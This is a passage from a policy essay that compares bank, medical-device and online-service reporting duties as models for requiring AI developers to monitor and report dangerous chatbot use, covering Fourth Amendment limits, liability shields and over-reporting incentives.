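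The 2022 law covers new devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. The maker must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, and must issue urgent updates for the most dangerous ones. It must also list the device's software components, which makes it easier to tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects the device.

This kind of monitoring can get security flaws fixed. In 2017, before the law existed, the FDA approved a software fix for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States that a nearby attacker could have reprogrammed. There were no known injuries. However, one successful repair is weak evidence that such rules prevent attacks, because nobody knows whether an attacker would have used the flaw.

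A similar duty for AI would intrude relatively little on privacy. Developers would have to collect reports of jailbreaks, test for new ones and fix them, which they could do without reading most users' conversations. But developers would miss an attacker who doesn't need a jailbreak, such as one who asks only questions the model is supposed to answer.

AI developers would also find repairs harder. An update can often permanently close a flaw in a pacemaker's code, but attackers can keep rewording a jailbreak. The FDA also has more leverage because it can keep a device off the market until the maker submits an adequate plan, whereas California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

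### Online services must report but need not search

Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, an online service must report apparent child sexual abuse material on its systems to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that Congress established. This duty applies only once the service has "actual knowledge" of the material, and the statute does not require the service to monitor its users or search for such material.

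A large service that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000, or $1 million for a repeat violation. Congress raised the maximums to these amounts, from $150,000 and $300,000, in the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), which also extended the duty to report to child sex trafficking and online enticement. Reports of trafficking rose by 323% in 2025 and reports of enticement by 158%, and NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes the increases partly to the new law. The wider duty changed what companies reported, but these figures do not show whether it stopped more crimes.

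NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025 and identified about 53,000, roughly one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. More than 10% of the technology companies' reports lacked the information needed to tell where the offence happened. Just over 300 companies filed reports, and five of them filed more than three quarters of the total.

Many services voluntarily search for child sexual abuse material, usually by hash matching. A hash is a short number, computed from a file, that works like a fingerprint. NCMEC's staff review an image at least three times before adding its hash to a list that companies can compare with users' uploads. At the end of 2025, the list had more than 12.1 million entries, and 78 companies had chosen to use it.

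Most AI misuse could not be detected by matching it against a list of known material. *Digital Dog Sniffers* (Park, 2025) describes a similar difficulty in detecting online drug deals, where people use slang, emojis and deliberate misspellings. Context matters even for some material that companies can match, since an extremist video may be recruitment in one post and news reporting in another. Chatbot prompts also depend on context.

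AI companies already take part in this reporting system, with mixed results. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025. Amazon's AI services submitted 1.1 million of them, about possible abuse material in training data, and none contained information the police could act on. The remaining reports included more than 30,000 about users who tried to generate abuse material by uploading a file and writing prompts, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. The number of reports alone would therefore be a misleading measure of whether an AI reporting duty works.

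It is unclear whether the statute requires chatbot providers to report child abuse material. As Park explains, it covers "electronic communication services" and "remote computing services", the same categories that the Stored Communications Act uses. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the judge held that OpenAI had not shown that this Act applies to ChatGPT. If chatbots fall into neither category, the reporting duty may not apply to them.

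### When a company searches for the government

Congress had a constitutional reason not to require searches. The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches by the government, but not searches that a private company makes on its own initiative. If a law requires a company to search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. The search might then need a warrant, and without one a judge could exclude the evidence, which could let some offenders go free.

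The main precedent is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), in which the US Supreme Court held that federal rules on drug testing had turned private railways into government agents. According to Park, every federal appeals court to consider the question has held that the child-abuse statute does not turn online services into government agents. The Ninth Circuit distinguished mandated reporting from mandated searching.

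Supporters of compulsory monitoring can also take some hope from *Skinner*, because the court still upheld the railway tests, which were meant to prevent accidents rather than gather evidence for prosecutions. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), by contrast, the court rejected a public hospital's policy of testing pregnant patients for cocaine and passing the results to the police. A law requiring AI providers to detect and block dangerous requests might therefore be easier to defend than one requiring them to search conversations for the police. But courts might not extend a ruling about drug tests for railway workers to the private conversations of millions of people.

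Banks are in a different position because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank's records, since they have shared that information with a third party. The court has become more reluctant to apply this reasoning to digital records. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), it held that police conduct a search when they obtain phone location data from a technology company, as WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) explains. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

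Courts have long protected the contents of letters and phone calls, and chat logs seem closer to those than to bank statements. The government could reply that a letter only passes through the post office, while a chatbot user writes to the provider's own system.

A provider's terms of service probably cannot remove the need for a warrant when police open files the provider has flagged. In *United States v. Lowers* (2026), Google had found suspected abuse material by hash matching, and the police opened the files without a warrant. ZwillGen's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Two Important Points for Providers* (2026) reports that the court held this search unlawful, even though Google's terms told users that it might scan their files. The court upheld the conviction for other reasons. Three federal appeals courts now consider such searches unlawful, and two disagree.

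These rulings give AI providers a reason to have a person read a flagged conversation before reporting it. The police can generally look without a warrant at what a private company's staff have already seen, but they may need one if only a classifier has flagged the conversation. Human review also removes many false alarms, though it lets strangers read more private conversations.

### Choosing what to require

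The three systems differ in what companies must look for, what they must report and how the law treats mistakes.

| | Banks | Makers of medical devices | Online services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to look | Yes, at customers' transactions | Yes, for security flaws in newer connected devices | None |
| What triggers a report | Reason to suspect a transaction of $5,000 or more | A death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | Actual knowledge of apparent child sexual exploitation |
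| Reports per year | 4.8 million, including other financial businesses | Over 2 million | 21.2 million |
| Protection for those who report | No liability to the customer | A report is not an admission of fault | No liability except for serious misconduct |

*Suspicious-activity reports for fiscal 2025; online services' reports for calendar 2025.*

A law that requires companies to report only what they actually know about rewards companies that never look, just as negligence law can reward a developer that keeps no logs. The Cooper Davis Act, which senators introduced in 2023, would have required online services to report certain drug crimes to the Drug Enforcement Administration. They would not have had to search for these crimes, but they could not have "deliberately" blinded themselves to obvious violations. The bill expired in January 2025. Park thinks it would have encouraged large-scale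 automated searches, although courts would probably still have treated the companies as private actors.

A similar clause for AI could cover a developer that deleted its logs to avoid discovering threats. It is less clear whether the clause would cover the developer in the water plant example, which kept its logs but never read them.

Legislators also have to decide how far to protect companies that report innocent people. Federal law shields financial firms from liability to their customers for filing reports, as FinCEN explained in 1996. Online services have similar protection, with exceptions such as intentional misconduct and actual malice. ZwillGen notes that the *Lowers* court read "apparent" abuse material to include images that may turn out to be legal, so services don't have to be certain an image is illegal before they report it.

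Such protection may keep a provider from staying silent about a real danger, but it may also lead the provider to report far too much. Suppose that filing a report costs $200 and failing to report a real threat brings a $1 million fine. If mistaken reports carry no liability, the provider saves money by reporting any conversation with more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of being a real threat. If it had to pay $10,000 to each innocent person it reported, it would report only conversations with a chance above about 1%. (These figures are invented and the calculation is original.) Both results are bad. Under the first rule, the police could not investigate thousands of innocent people for each real threat. Under the second, the provider would not report a 0.5% chance of a school shooting, which is high enough to justify a call to the police.

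The fine in this example is for missing a case. A regulator could instead fine a company for lacking a reasonable monitoring system, which would reduce the pressure to report everything. Banking regulators already examine systems as well as individual reports. From 2015 to 2018, they cited about 23% of the banks they supervised each year for violations, but few of these violations involved weaknesses in a bank's overall programme. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in three cases, including one against TD Bank.

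Inspecting monitoring systems can also reward paperwork. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed judging banks' anti-money-laundering programmes by how well they combat crime rather than by technical compliance alone. Under the proposal, once a bank had properly set up its programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious deficiencies in running it. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026), FinCEN accepts that banks cannot detect every illicit transaction. Legislators could likewise accept in an AI law that companies cannot detect every jailbreak.

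Compulsory reporting also takes away some of innocent people's privacy, and they may never find out. FinCEN's rules forbid financial firms from telling customers about reports filed on them. The secrecy keeps criminals from destroying evidence or moving their money, but it also prevents innocent customers from correcting mistakes. The reports go into a database that 464 government agencies can search. A comparable database for AI would hold people's questions about their health, marriages and fears, and some people might stop asking for help if they knew that a classifier could put their words in it.
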